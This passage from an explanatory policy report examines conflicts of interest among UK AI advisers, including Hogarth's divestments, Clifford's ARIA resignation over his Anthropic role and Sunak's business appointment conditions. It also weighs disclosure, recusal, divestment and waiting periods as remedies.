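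He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that officials considered out of scope, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He sold each holding at its June 2023 value, whenever the sale took place, so he could not profit from a favourable test result or a change in policy. If a holding had risen from £100,000 to £300,000 by the time of the sale, he would have received £100,000 and the buyer would have gained the other £200,000. The register doesn't name the buyers.

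Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep what he learned confidential. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural throughout, but his agreement kept him out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope.

These terms were fairly strict, and they dealt well with the worry that he would profit from the job. They could not remove the knowledge and contacts he had gained as an AI investor, which were presumably much of the reason for appointing him.

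### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Few people have advised British governments on AI in as many roles as Clifford. He represented Sunak at the Bletchley summit, sat on AISI's advisory board, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the Labour government and became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. From 2022 he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money.

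For his post as adviser, Matt Clifford agreed to make no new investments in AI and to sell his stake in Faculty for no more than it was worth when he signed, according to *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For ten weeks after the post ended, he could not take part in Entrepreneur First's investment decisions or advise the AI companies it had backed. These terms protected against an adviser using inside knowledge to invest, but did not bar him from later taking a job with an AI developer.

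On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA. Anthropic said the two roles would not conflict, according to *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Chi Onwurah disagreed. In her letter of 4 September to Kanishka Narayan, which the House of Commons published, she called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked:

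1. How had the government made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence?
2. What assessment had it carried out before agreeing that Clifford could keep the chair?
3. What would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information obtained through ARIA, intentionally or otherwise?
4. Were there any circumstances in which a conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal?

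Clifford resigned two days later. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026) notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the same facts support both versions. Onwurah said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on 18 September that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed terms with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. Under these terms, Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company.

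McDonald had also agreed that Clifford would stay on until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. Clifford would therefore work for both organisations for about nine weeks. During that time, ARIA was not to agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it had used the safeguards.

This answered Onwurah's first and third questions reasonably well. On the second, McDonald named the code officials had followed but did not explain their reasoning. He did not answer the fourth. He said he was confident in the safeguards and had asked officials to consider ways to strengthen the department's procedures, but gave no example of a conflict that recusal could not solve.

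Officials had almost five weeks to consider the arrangement in private and judged it workable, but it ended four days after it became public. They may have been right that Clifford would keep to the terms, since nobody has shown that he misused either position. But a conflict of interest weakens trust even in honest decisions, and officials who deliberate in secret will struggle to predict that loss of trust.

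### What the remedies fail to prevent

Disclosure lets other people take an interest into account. The British registers are quite thorough about shares, jobs and family. Clifford's, for example, mentions a relative at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, who had also been on secondment to the department. But the registers do not record that an adviser has argued for ten years that AI may kill everyone, or has built a reputation on saying that it won't. Disclosure also gives no guidance on how far to discount what someone says, so if every well-informed witness has an interest, a minister who reads all the declarations will have a reason to doubt everybody and no way to choose between them.

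Recusal, or leaving the room when a conflict arises, works well for a single contract but badly for the chair of an agency whose research, in Onwurah's description, is often related to AI or dependent on it. The chair could hardly lead the agency if they left for every such item, and if they stayed for the general discussion, they could still influence which projects people thought worth proposing.

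Divestment stops someone profiting from investments they already own, but it doesn't remove the hope of a future job at the company. An official who owns no shares may still be reluctant to offend a company that could pay them several times a civil service salary in two years.

Waiting periods are meant to deal with that hope by delaying the new job or limiting what the person can do in it. Rishi Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, 14 months after he left office, and said he would give the money to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) set conditions that lasted until July 2026, two years after his last day as a minister. He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government work.

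The committee admitted that it was hard to show that everything Sunak had learned in office was out of date. Most secrets about AI models lose their value within two years, but a former Prime Minister will still remember how people in the Treasury think and which officials matter, and can explain this inside a company without lobbying anyone. A much longer wait would discourage the people the government most needs to hire, because a researcher who had to spend even two years away from AI after leaving AISI would return with obsolete skills.

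All four remedies are for people who have both a public role and a private interest. They do very little about an expert who openly works for a company. Demis Hassabis, for example, was on GO-Science's list in 2023 and spoke to Burnham in November 2026. He was there to talk about Google DeepMind's research, so it would have made no sense to ask him to give up his interest in the company first, or to leave when the conversation turned to AI.

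Officials can reduce their dependence on such people by asking for evidence that others can check, such as test records, incident logs and access to the model. A company can refuse, as Anthropic did with its latest model in September, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Officials can also put the same question to rival companies separately, since each has some reason to correct the others' exaggerations. This fails when the rivals share an interest, such as avoiding a costly law. Former employees can speak more freely, but some still own shares, and their knowledge goes out of date within months.

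The government could instead employ enough specialists to question what companies tell it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to protect and strengthen AISI's access to talent, and argues that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. But AISI has to recruit from the same small group of people as the AI laboratories. When its staff leave, the companies whose models they tested are among their most likely next employers.
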